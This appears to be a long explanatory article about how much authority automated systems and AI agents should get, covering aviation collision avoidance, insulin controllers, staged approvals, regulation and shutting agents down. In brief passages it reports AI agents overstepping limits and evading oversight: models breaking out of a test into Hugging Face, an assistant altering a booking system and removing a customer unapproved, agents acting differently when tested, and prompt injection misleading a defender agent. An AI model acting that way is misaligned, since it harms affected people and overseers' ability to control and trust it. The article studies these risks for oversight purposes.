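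Quotas limit how much of a resource an account can use. Linux can cap an agent's disk space, memory and number of running programs, so an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the disk and stop the server from recording new readings. Quotas don't restrict deletion, because deleting files reduces the space in use.

A rate limit on deletions, such as the nightly cap of five gigabytes suggested earlier, needs extra software because ordinary Linux file systems have no such setting. The owner can remove the agent's permission to delete files and have it send deletion requests to a small program that runs under another account. That program counts what it has deleted and stops at the cap. It should measure the files itself, because relying on sizes reported by the agent would be like sharing a sensor with it. The agent must also be unable to edit the program, its count or its settings.

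These safeguards need proof tests as much as a shutdown valve does. An administrator could put a dummy file in each protected directory and try every month to delete it from the agent's account. This would reveal a lock that someone had removed for maintenance and forgotten to restore.

The owner should also count how often the safeguards refuse an action, because each refusal is a demand on the safety layer. Suppose an agent attempts 10 forbidden deletions a year, spread evenly across the protected directories, and one directory in 100 is missing its lock. The owner can then expect to lose a directory about once in 10 years. If the agent takes on ten times as much work and makes mistakes at the same rate, the expected loss rises to one directory a year, even though the locks are as reliable as before.

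## Automatic action where a person would be too slow

When two airliners are on a collision course, a fighter jet is diving towards a mountain, or the blood sugar of a person with diabetes is falling overnight, aviation and medicine let machines choose the action, and often carry it out, without human approval. Refusing a command, which is how a file lock protects a file, would not help in these situations.

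### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last defence against a mid-air collision. It works independently of air traffic control, by sending radio signals to nearby aircraft and reading the replies from their transponders, which report altitude. According to a booklet on the system from the FAA, TCAS decides when to act mainly from the time left, not the distance:

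seconds to closest approach = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

If two jets are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, they will meet in 8 ÷ 900 × 3,600 = 32 seconds. At 300 knots they would have 96 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic at 48 seconds and orders a manoeuvre at 35, provided the aircraft are also close enough in altitude. The formula fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, two aircraft a nautical mile apart have three minutes by this measure, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles at those altitudes.

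TCAS chooses the manoeuvre by calculating where a climb and a descent would each leave the aircraft at the closest point of approach. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The calculation assumes that a pilot responds within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, enough to move the aircraft roughly 700 feet in the time available.

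Developers tuned these rules with millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots, so engineers could study its alerts without anyone acting on them. In 1987 pilots saw and followed alerts from an improved version. Safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90% but would also cause a few new ones. It gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and a wrong altitude report can cause errors in its alerts.

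### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one controller in Zurich was handling the whole area, moving between two screens ten feet apart because of an unexpected arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephones, so a German controller who noticed the danger could not get through.

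Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either TCAS order, repeated the instruction to descend and then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

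Each crew had followed its training. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator trained its pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller came first. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners 17 months earlier.

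German investigators concluded that the TCAS order should have priority, because it appears only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide aviation standards, strengthened its rules accordingly, effective November 27, 2003. Pilots now have to follow the order at once, unless that would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

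Giving a human the last word is not always the safest arrangement, though people often assume it is. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller had older information than the collision-avoidance system and contradicted one of the two coordinated instructions it had given the crews. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed the controller or both had obeyed the system. The owner of any automatic system therefore needs to settle in advance whose instruction counts when there is no time to discuss it.

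### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

In the terms used for AI agents, TCAS originally automated the choice of action but not its execution. Pilots still flew the manoeuvre, with no time to review the choice, and often flew it badly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) compared radar recordings from core European airspace with the manoeuvres that TCAS had ordered. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes the main results from an earlier edition of the study. Crews responded correctly to 58.7 percent of orders overall, but to only 33.7 percent of orders to climb or descend. Most of the others responded too weakly, and some did nothing or went the wrong way.

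Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. The autopilot aims for the ordered vertical speed plus a margin of 200 feet a minute, and afterwards guides the aircraft back towards its selected altitude. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and that about a third of Airbus A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function in use by September 2021. All A350s and A380s have it.

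The pilots can take over at any time, but seldom do. In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of the cases where TCAS ordered a manoeuvre. This shows that pilots accept the function, but not how many collisions it prevents, and Airbus has an interest in promoting it. The case for automatic execution is still strong here, because the only job left for the pilot is to copy a number from a display into the controls, and people usually do this more slowly and less accurately than the job requires.

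### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot follow an order. Fighter pilots can pass out in tight turns, or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the jet's position with a digital map of the terrain. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that if a crash is imminent, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

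Auto GCAS acts at almost the last moment when a recovery would still work. Suppose a jet is losing 600 feet a second and needs 1,800 feet to roll upright and pull out of the dive. At 3,000 feet above the ground, it has (3,000 − 1,800) ÷ 600 = 2 seconds before the system must take over. Acting five seconds before that deadline, at 4,800 feet, would be safer in this dive, but fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The design rules that Air Combat Command describes therefore require Auto GCAS to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

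Waiting this long also makes the decision easier, because the system only has to calculate whether the jet can still miss the ground. If it acted ten seconds before impact, it would have to predict whether the pilot planned to pull up.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest total, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, is older and counts 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. Neither F-16 count covers the F-22. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports three F-22 incidents involving the system, one of them a fully confirmed save. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of the F-16 pilots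 saved was a trainee who had lost consciousness.

These counts exclude false activations, so they measure only the system's benefits. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing, since Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two of its jet types.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes. An algorithm then calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it.

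Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops insulin delivery if it predicts a low level, and increases delivery if it predicts a high one. It can also give an extra dose at most once an hour, but only 60 percent of the amount the standard calculation recommends. These limits leave room for error, since insulin can't be removed from the body. Users still enter their meals, because otherwise the algorithm would react only after their glucose had begun to rise.

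If the sensor fails, the system cannot simply shut off the pump, because going without insulin is dangerous too. A document republished by Innolitics describes the fallback in Omnipod 5, a competing product. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it delivers at most a preprogrammed background rate of insulin. It resumes full automation when valid readings return.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to the automated system Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor and a pump without it. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 percent to 71 percent, while the other group stayed at 59 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person using the automated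 system had ketoacidosis. The trial is good evidence of everyday benefit, but it was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 and set conditions, called special controls, for all devices of this type. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires makers to provide clinical data from intended users, test whether they can use the device safely, and prove that treatment stays safe when a connection drops. Unless the FDA approves an alternative, the controller may take readings only from cleared sensors and send commands only to cleared pumps. It must record its commands, alarms and malfunctions. Makers may also have to keep collecting data after the device goes on sale, to look for rare harms that a trial would miss.

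MobiHealthNews quotes the FDA's warning that the first such controller could still miscalculate a dose, lose contact with another device or be compromised by a cyber attack.

### When automatic action is justified

Aviation and diabetes care gave machines this freedom under similar conditions.

| | TCAS with autopilot | Auto GCAS | Insulin controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible actions** | Change or hold vertical speed | Roll upright and pull up | Adjust insulin within dose limits |
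| **Measurable trigger** | Time to closest approach | Time left to recover | Present and predicted glucose |
| **Known safe state** | Enough vertical separation | Flying clear of the ground | Background insulin rate |
| **Deadline** | About 35 seconds at cruising height | A second or two | A decision every five minutes, day and night |
| **Testing** | Simulations and airline trials | Flight tests | Clinical trials |

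The deadlines differ more than the other conditions. A person could easily make one insulin decision in five minutes, but could not make 288 a day, including while asleep. The question is therefore whether a person can reliably act in time, which depends on more than reaction speed.

A short deadline does not by itself justify automatic action. Boeing's MCAS had one narrow action and a measurable trigger, but it relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. Auto GCAS would be just as dangerous with an inaccurate terrain map. The trigger has to be reliable as well as measurable, and the total effect of repeated actions needs a limit.

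All three machines also have a very limited job. TCAS doesn't choose the destination, and Control-IQ can't prescribe another drug. The designers could therefore work out most of the situations in which the machines would act, and test them thousands or millions of times.

### Cyber attacks that outrun an analyst

Computer security seems to offer a similar case for letting AI agents act alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to work out within hours how to exploit a flaw, and to target many victims at once. The argument is that if attackers use agents that work all night at machine speed, defenders need agents that can respond without waiting for a person.

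The time a defender has depends on the stage of the attack. If attackers need a few hours to exploit a new flaw, that is too fast for a company that installs security updates once a month, but a person still has time to approve an urgent update. After a break-in, defenders have less time. CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. When the software company Splunk tested ten families of ransomware in 2022, the fastest encrypted nearly 100,000 files in under six minutes, and the median was about 43 minutes. An analyst on duty might stop an average attack, but an analyst asleep at home would not stop the fast ones.

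Security products already respond automatically at this stage by isolating a compromised machine. They block its network connections except the one to the security service, so staff can investigate the machine and later reconnect it. A related measure, containment, makes other computers refuse connections from a hijacked account. In October 2023 Microsoft reported that automatic containment had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August. It later put the average time to disrupt a ransomware attack at three minutes. That is much shorter than CrowdStrike's average time for an attacker's first move, but too long for the 51-second case.

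Microsoft sells the product it is reporting on, and its numbers depend on a judgement about which devices the attackers would otherwise have encrypted. They also leave out how often the product isolated something harmless. If the water utility has 500 office computers and the detector wrongly isolates one machine in 10,000 each day, that would cause about 18 false isolations a year. If staff can reconnect a laptop in half an hour, this is a small disruption to accept for stopping one ransomware attack.

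Isolating an office laptop meets the conditions fairly well because it is a single action, people can reverse it, and it leaves the laptop's files in place. The trigger is the weakest part. Suspicious behaviour is harder to measure than altitude, and an attacker, unlike terrain, can study the detector and avoid it, or set it off deliberately to disconnect machines the utility needs.

### What a general-purpose agent lacks

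The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice on AI agents on July 24, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left the usual safeguards off for that test. The agency expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. But it still recommends minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and ways to halt an agent and reverse its actions, and it makes no exception for emergencies.

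An agent defending a network meets the condition about deadlines, at least sometimes, because it can read an alert at three in the morning and respond before a technician can. It fails most of the other conditions unless its owner restricts it.

An agent with administrator rights can take a wide range of actions. If told to stop an intrusion, it could isolate a laptop, but it could also change everyone's passwords, delete suspicious files or shut down a server. In August the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to a much smaller case in which an agent acted unexpectedly. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal, and the user had approved neither step.

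The trigger is also unclear, because an agent forms a judgement from logs, emails and whatever else it reads. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it ignore an intrusion or treat a healthy server as infected. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, can receive a false altitude, but the data it receives can't change the rule it applies.

Agents are also harder to test for the same reasons. Engineers could simulate millions of TCAS encounters because a few numbers, such as distance and vertical speed, described each one. An agent's inputs can include any text, its actions can include any command, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Good results on past attacks are useful, but they cover far less of what the agent might encounter.

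Simpler software is a better choice than an agent when the deadline is very short, even though speed is the main argument for giving agents this freedom. If an attack will spread in 51 seconds, a fixed rule can isolate the machine immediately, while an agent that first reads the logs and considers several explanations may use most of that time. If the attack will take hours, the agent has time to investigate, but a person also has time to approve what it proposes. An agent adds most when an attack takes minutes, the evidence is too complicated for a fixed rule and no analyst is awake.

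The utility could let an AI agent isolate machines without giving it administrator rights. The agent might have permission only to request isolation, and only for machines on a list that people have approved. A separate program would carry out the requests and stop after five machines in an hour. Isolation would leave each machine in a known safe state, and the restrictions would limit the damage if someone deceived the agent. The agent's judgement would still be less predictable than a trigger based on a measurement, so the list should contain only machines that the utility can manage without for a night.

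The server that collects pump readings would not be on that list, since disconnecting it could leave the operators without the numbers they rely on. The utility's engineers could instead prepare an action that cuts the server's connection to the office network but keeps its connection to the pumps. They could test this on a quiet afternoon with the operators watching, then let a fixed rule or the agent trigger it at night.

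## How regulators and operators widen authority in stages

Under staged authority, an owner gives a system little freedom at first and adds more as evidence of its reliability builds up. A small example is testing an emergency action while operators watch before letting software trigger it at night. Europe's aviation regulator, Google and the state of Utah have all used stages for AI, but they differ in what has to happen before the next stage begins.

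### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how the system and its human user share the work. Its March 2024 concept paper had already divided each of the top three levels in two, based on the AI's part in decisions and how much authority the user keeps. The examples below for levels 1B to 3A come from that paper, and the others are illustrations.

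| Level | What the AI does | Example | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded engine data for storage | Unaffected |
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Predicting an aircraft's path on a controller's screen | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes | Full |
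| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Continuing an automatic landing, which the pilot can abandon | Full |
| 2B | Shares decisions with a person | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person responds to alerts | Flying a fleet of drones, any of which an operator can stop | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Flying a drone that nobody supervises | None |

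The scheme and the five grades of control both draw on the same research by Parasuraman and colleagues. Explanation and proposal fall within Level 1, and approved action falls within Level 2A, which includes carrying out a step the user has chosen.

But Level 2A also covers an AI that makes the decision itself, provided the user can override it. During a landing, this may be about as safe as requiring the user's approval, because a pilot who disagrees with the AI has time to climb away. It is much less safe for deleting a file, which may be gone before anyone can object. An owner who applies EASA's levels to a server should therefore consider a right to override much weaker than a right to approve.

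EASA classifies a system by the highest level it can reach, even if it usually operates at a lower one, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. Under this rule, a coding agent that normally asks for approval but has a setting to skip it would be classified by what it can do without approval. This is sensible because many users switch approval prompts off.

The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the user must be able to intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3A the user can step in only when safety requires it, usually after an alert. EASA wrote that this transfer of authority would require rethinking who is accountable.

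The levels measure a system's authority. Aviation grades the severity of a failure separately, from A (could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). In 2024 EASA said it would at first accept machine learning in aircraft only below grades A and B, and in some cases only at grade D. These limits apply at every level of authority, so a system that only gives advice can still be too critical to approve. EASA therefore starts with less critical functions as well as less authority, and plans to relax the limits as experience grows.

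### The state of EASA's proposals

EASA's rules for AI are still drafts, which it published for comment on November 10, 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal covers evidence that the AI works, the role of the people using it, and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to systems that learn from data, while generative AI will come later. The proposal therefore offers little help yet to anyone who wants to certify an agent built on a language model.

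The consultation closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on September 10 that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, was also still to come.

Developers are mostly building for the lower levels. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition that month, is a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. AVweb quotes its maker as saying the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would probably put the system at Level 1B.

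EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on June 3, 2026, and took comments until August 12. The proposed issue adds Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated facts and rules.

A blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ways of supervising a Level 3 system. A person can respond to alerts remotely, or an independent "operational oversight system" can replace the human monitor. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents is similar to the second.

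According to the post, the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data before anyone relies on it. Piedmont Airlines did this with a TCAS prototype in 1982. The draft would also lower the required level of assurance by one step if an AI makes operations safer overall, but never for functions where a failure would be catastrophic.

### When an AI tool needs its own approval

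Much of the AI in aviation will be used in offices and workshops, not on aircraft. In its conference paper, EASA suggests basing the requirements for these tools on how people use their output. If someone fully and independently verifies the output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its purpose. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. This approach is not a rule in force.

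Suppose an airline uses AI to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an inspector also examines every blade without seeing the AI's answer, the inspector is as likely as before to catch a crack that the AI misses. If the inspector examines only the blades that the AI flags, a blade with a missed crack goes back into service. Safety depends on the AI only in the second case, although the software is the same in both.

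The words "fully" and "independently" make the test demanding. Inspectors would have to check every blade, rather than one in ten, and judge each one before seeing the AI's answer, which could otherwise sway them as wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists.

Full verification can take as much effort as doing the work by hand, so it makes most sense where checking is much easier than doing. At the water utility, an agent might copy old pump readings to an archive before deleting them. A short program can compare every copy with its original, so nobody has to trust the agent's report that the copying succeeded. But no program can confirm that the utility will never need a file again, so if the agent decides which files to delete permanently, the utility is relying on the agent's judgement.

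### Google's cooling system, from advice to control

Google moved an AI from advice to direct control of physical equipment well before language-model agents existed. Its data centres use a lot of electricity to cool their servers. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, described a system that had learned from past sensor readings how pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect energy use. The system recommended settings, which human operators reviewed and applied.

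In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent and cut overhead, meaning all the energy a data centre uses beyond its computing equipment, by 15 percent. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15 percent cut would save 1.8 units, or about 1.6 percent of its total electricity. That is a lot of money at Google's scale, but much less than readers might expect from the headline.

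The operators learned useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling across more equipment. But they told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind and Google announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards any action it has low confidence in and checks the rest against safety limits the operators have set. It then sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits.

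If the AI breaks a limit or an operator takes over, control passes smoothly to the conventional rules that ran the cooling before, much as in the Simplex design.

Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Savings began at about 12 percent and reached about 30 percent after nine months, as the system collected more data. The 2018 figure is not directly comparable to the 40 percent from 2016 because the two came from different tests.

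Google replaced operators' review of each recommendation with two automatic checks and a tested fallback, so the change relied on more than a good record. Cooling also suits this approach because temperatures change gradually, sensors measure them continuously and the old controls still work.

Later evidence supports the method but suggests smaller savings elsewhere. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and other organisations, tested a related system at two commercial sites and found energy savings of about 9 percent at one and 13 percent at the other. Across all of Google's large data centres, the company's published overhead fell from about 12 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2024. New buildings and equipment probably account for some of that, so the AI's contribution is hard to determine.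 The 2018 post also omits how often operators or the automatic fallback took control back, which would be more useful for judging safety than the energy savings.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah defines its stages by the number of patients. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

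For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

In EASA's terms, the AI moves from Level 1 to Level 2 or 3 at the 101st patient, because from then on patients can receive a prescription that nobody has approved. Reviewing the decision the next day is still useful, because the physician can phone the patient and stop the treatment.

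Restricting which drugs the AI can prescribe protects patients as much as the reviews do. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. This excludes isotretinoin, a drug that people take by mouth for severe acne and that can cause serious birth defects. A wrong choice from the list might irritate a patient's skin or leave the acne untreated. Some creams and gels are also unsuitable during pregnancy, so the AI still has to ask about it.

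Utah already had a pilot in which another company's AI renews nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Politico reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handled that class alone. Reviewing each class separately is a sensible precaution, because the AI's good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence of how it will do with another.

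### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI's true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes can go 100 cases without one. If it makes an error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>

A system with a 1 percent error rate has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 trials without an error, if errors are independent. That chance falls to 13 percent at an error rate of 2 percent, and to just under 5 percent at 3 percent. A clean run of 100 trials therefore rules out error rates of about 3 percent or more, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower ones.

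Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the true error rate were 2 percent and the AI happened to pass the first stage, about eight of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. That may be an acceptable risk in exchange for faster treatment when the prescription is for acne cream, but it would not be for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose.

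The rule assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 100 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 6 percent. The rule also assumes that later cases resemble the early ones. If the first 100 patients are mostly healthy teenagers, their results are weak evidence about pregnant women or people who take several other drugs. Results from one version of the AI model are also weaker evidence about a new version.

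The owner of a trial should also decide, before the first case, what counts as an error and how to respond to one. One error in 100 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7 percent, but an owner who decides whether an error counts only after seeing it will usually find a reason to continue.

The weekly samples, by contrast, are meant to show whether the AI is getting worse. Larger samples reveal a decline sooner. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 2 percent, each week's sample has a 33 percent chance of containing an error, so the first one would take three weeks to appear on average.

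By the same arithmetic, an agent that deletes logs every night at the water utility could still have an error rate of nearly 3 percent after 100 nights without a mistake, or about 11 bad nights a year. To show that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in ten years, the utility would need about 11,000 clean nights, or 30 years of testing. Simulated servers could provide cases faster, but the results would be useful only if those servers resembled the real one in the ways that affect the agent's error rate.

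A clean trial is reasonable evidence for letting the agent delete files that the utility can restore from a backup, but very weak evidence for letting it delete the only copy of anything.

### Official advice on AI agents

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Like the December 2025 guidance on industrial plants, it is not binding.

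The guidance also calls for human approval before any high-impact action. This matters even for agents that do only low-risk work, because a low-risk task can include a dangerous step. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, someone asks an agent that installs security updates to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes records that investigators might need after an attack.

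The agencies say that resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records should wait for a person's approval. They recommend holding any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges how much a deletion will affect, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, would also misjudge whether to ask about it. A fixed list of actions avoids this problem, although someone has to keep it up to date.

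The guidance recommends starting with restricted access and increasing it in phases, using continuing evaluation to decide when to expand and when to go back. It suggests cutting an agent's permissions automatically if it behaves unexpectedly. Unlike Utah's terms, it gives no numbers, so two organisations could both follow it and require very different amounts of evidence.

The agencies warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which would make any trial of an agent harder to interpret. An agent that detects signs of a test might behave better than usual, unlike a creatinine test or a cooling pump. The rule of three would then understate the risk, because the supervised cases would not represent the unsupervised ones. Making some unannounced checks after the trial ends would reduce this problem.

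Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to widen it. In another invented example from the guidance, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can manage purchasing. The company reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. A staged plan should therefore include regular reviews of what the agent can reach, even when nobody has asked to expand its access.

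### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An AI that helps prevent dangerous pressure at the water utility would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that tidies old logs probably would not.

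Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. For critical infrastructure, the developer assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

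These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply to critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2, 2028. Aviation is handled separately. The Act provides for its requirements to be carried over into aviation law, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

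Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is already in force but requires much less. Its main purpose is to limit the government's power to restrict people's use of computers. It also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law requires this policy after deployment, so it is not a condition for giving an AI control.

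| | Status in December 2026 | Who approves the system | Who approves each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utah's terms for Nolla Health** | Binding on the company | The state | A physician for the first 100 patients, then nobody in advance |
| **EU AI Act, critical infrastructure** | Law, with duties from December 2027 | The developer, by self-assessment | Nobody in advance, but a person must be able to intervene |
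| **Montana's Right to Compute Act** | Law in force | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Six agencies' guidance on agents** | Advice | The organisation, in phases | A person, for high-impact actions |
| **EASA's NPA 2025-07** | Draft | The aviation authority | A person at Level 1, and at Level 2 a person who can override |

Only the advice calls for human approval of high-impact actions across industries. Some older laws set stricter rules for a single industry. In the US, for example, only licensed operators may handle a nuclear reactor's controls, and the SEC requires automatic limits on brokers' orders. Outside such industries, a company could let an agent delete critical records without human approval, and in most places this would break no law written for AI.

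The postponement in Europe also affects systems put into use before the new date. The Act's transitional rules exempt most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A private water company that installs an AI safety component in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the oversight requirements.

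## Stopping an agent, undoing its work and returning to manual control

Even an agent that earned its permissions over months of supervised work will eventually do something its owner does not want. The owner then has to stop it, undo what it did and perhaps run the system by hand for a while, all of which are hard to improvise in the middle of the night.

### What keeps running after the conversation ends

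Closing an agent's chat window usually stops the model from requesting new actions, but it may not stop what the agent has already started. Suppose the agent on the water utility's server has started a background program to compress old pump readings, scheduled another run for 2 a.m. and logged in to the cloud service that holds the archive. If a technician notices that the agent chose the wrong directory and closes the window, the program, the scheduled run and the login session may all remain active.

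| What to cut | Why it may outlast the conversation | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The host program may keep running without its window, and the agent may have started other agents | Stop the host program or block its access to the model |
| Running processes | On Linux, a program can detach itself from the session that started it | End every program under the agent's account |
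| Credentials | A token works for any program that holds it, including a script the agent left behind | Revoke it at the service that issued it |
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system starts them at the set time, with no model involved | Disable them |

The technician should disable the agent's scheduled jobs and account before ending its processes, or some of them may start again. Administrators often set up servers to restart any program that stops unexpectedly, so the agent's host program could be running again within seconds. Stopping the agent is much easier if it has a separate account. If it has been running under the technician's own account, the technician has to work out which programs and jobs are the agent's.

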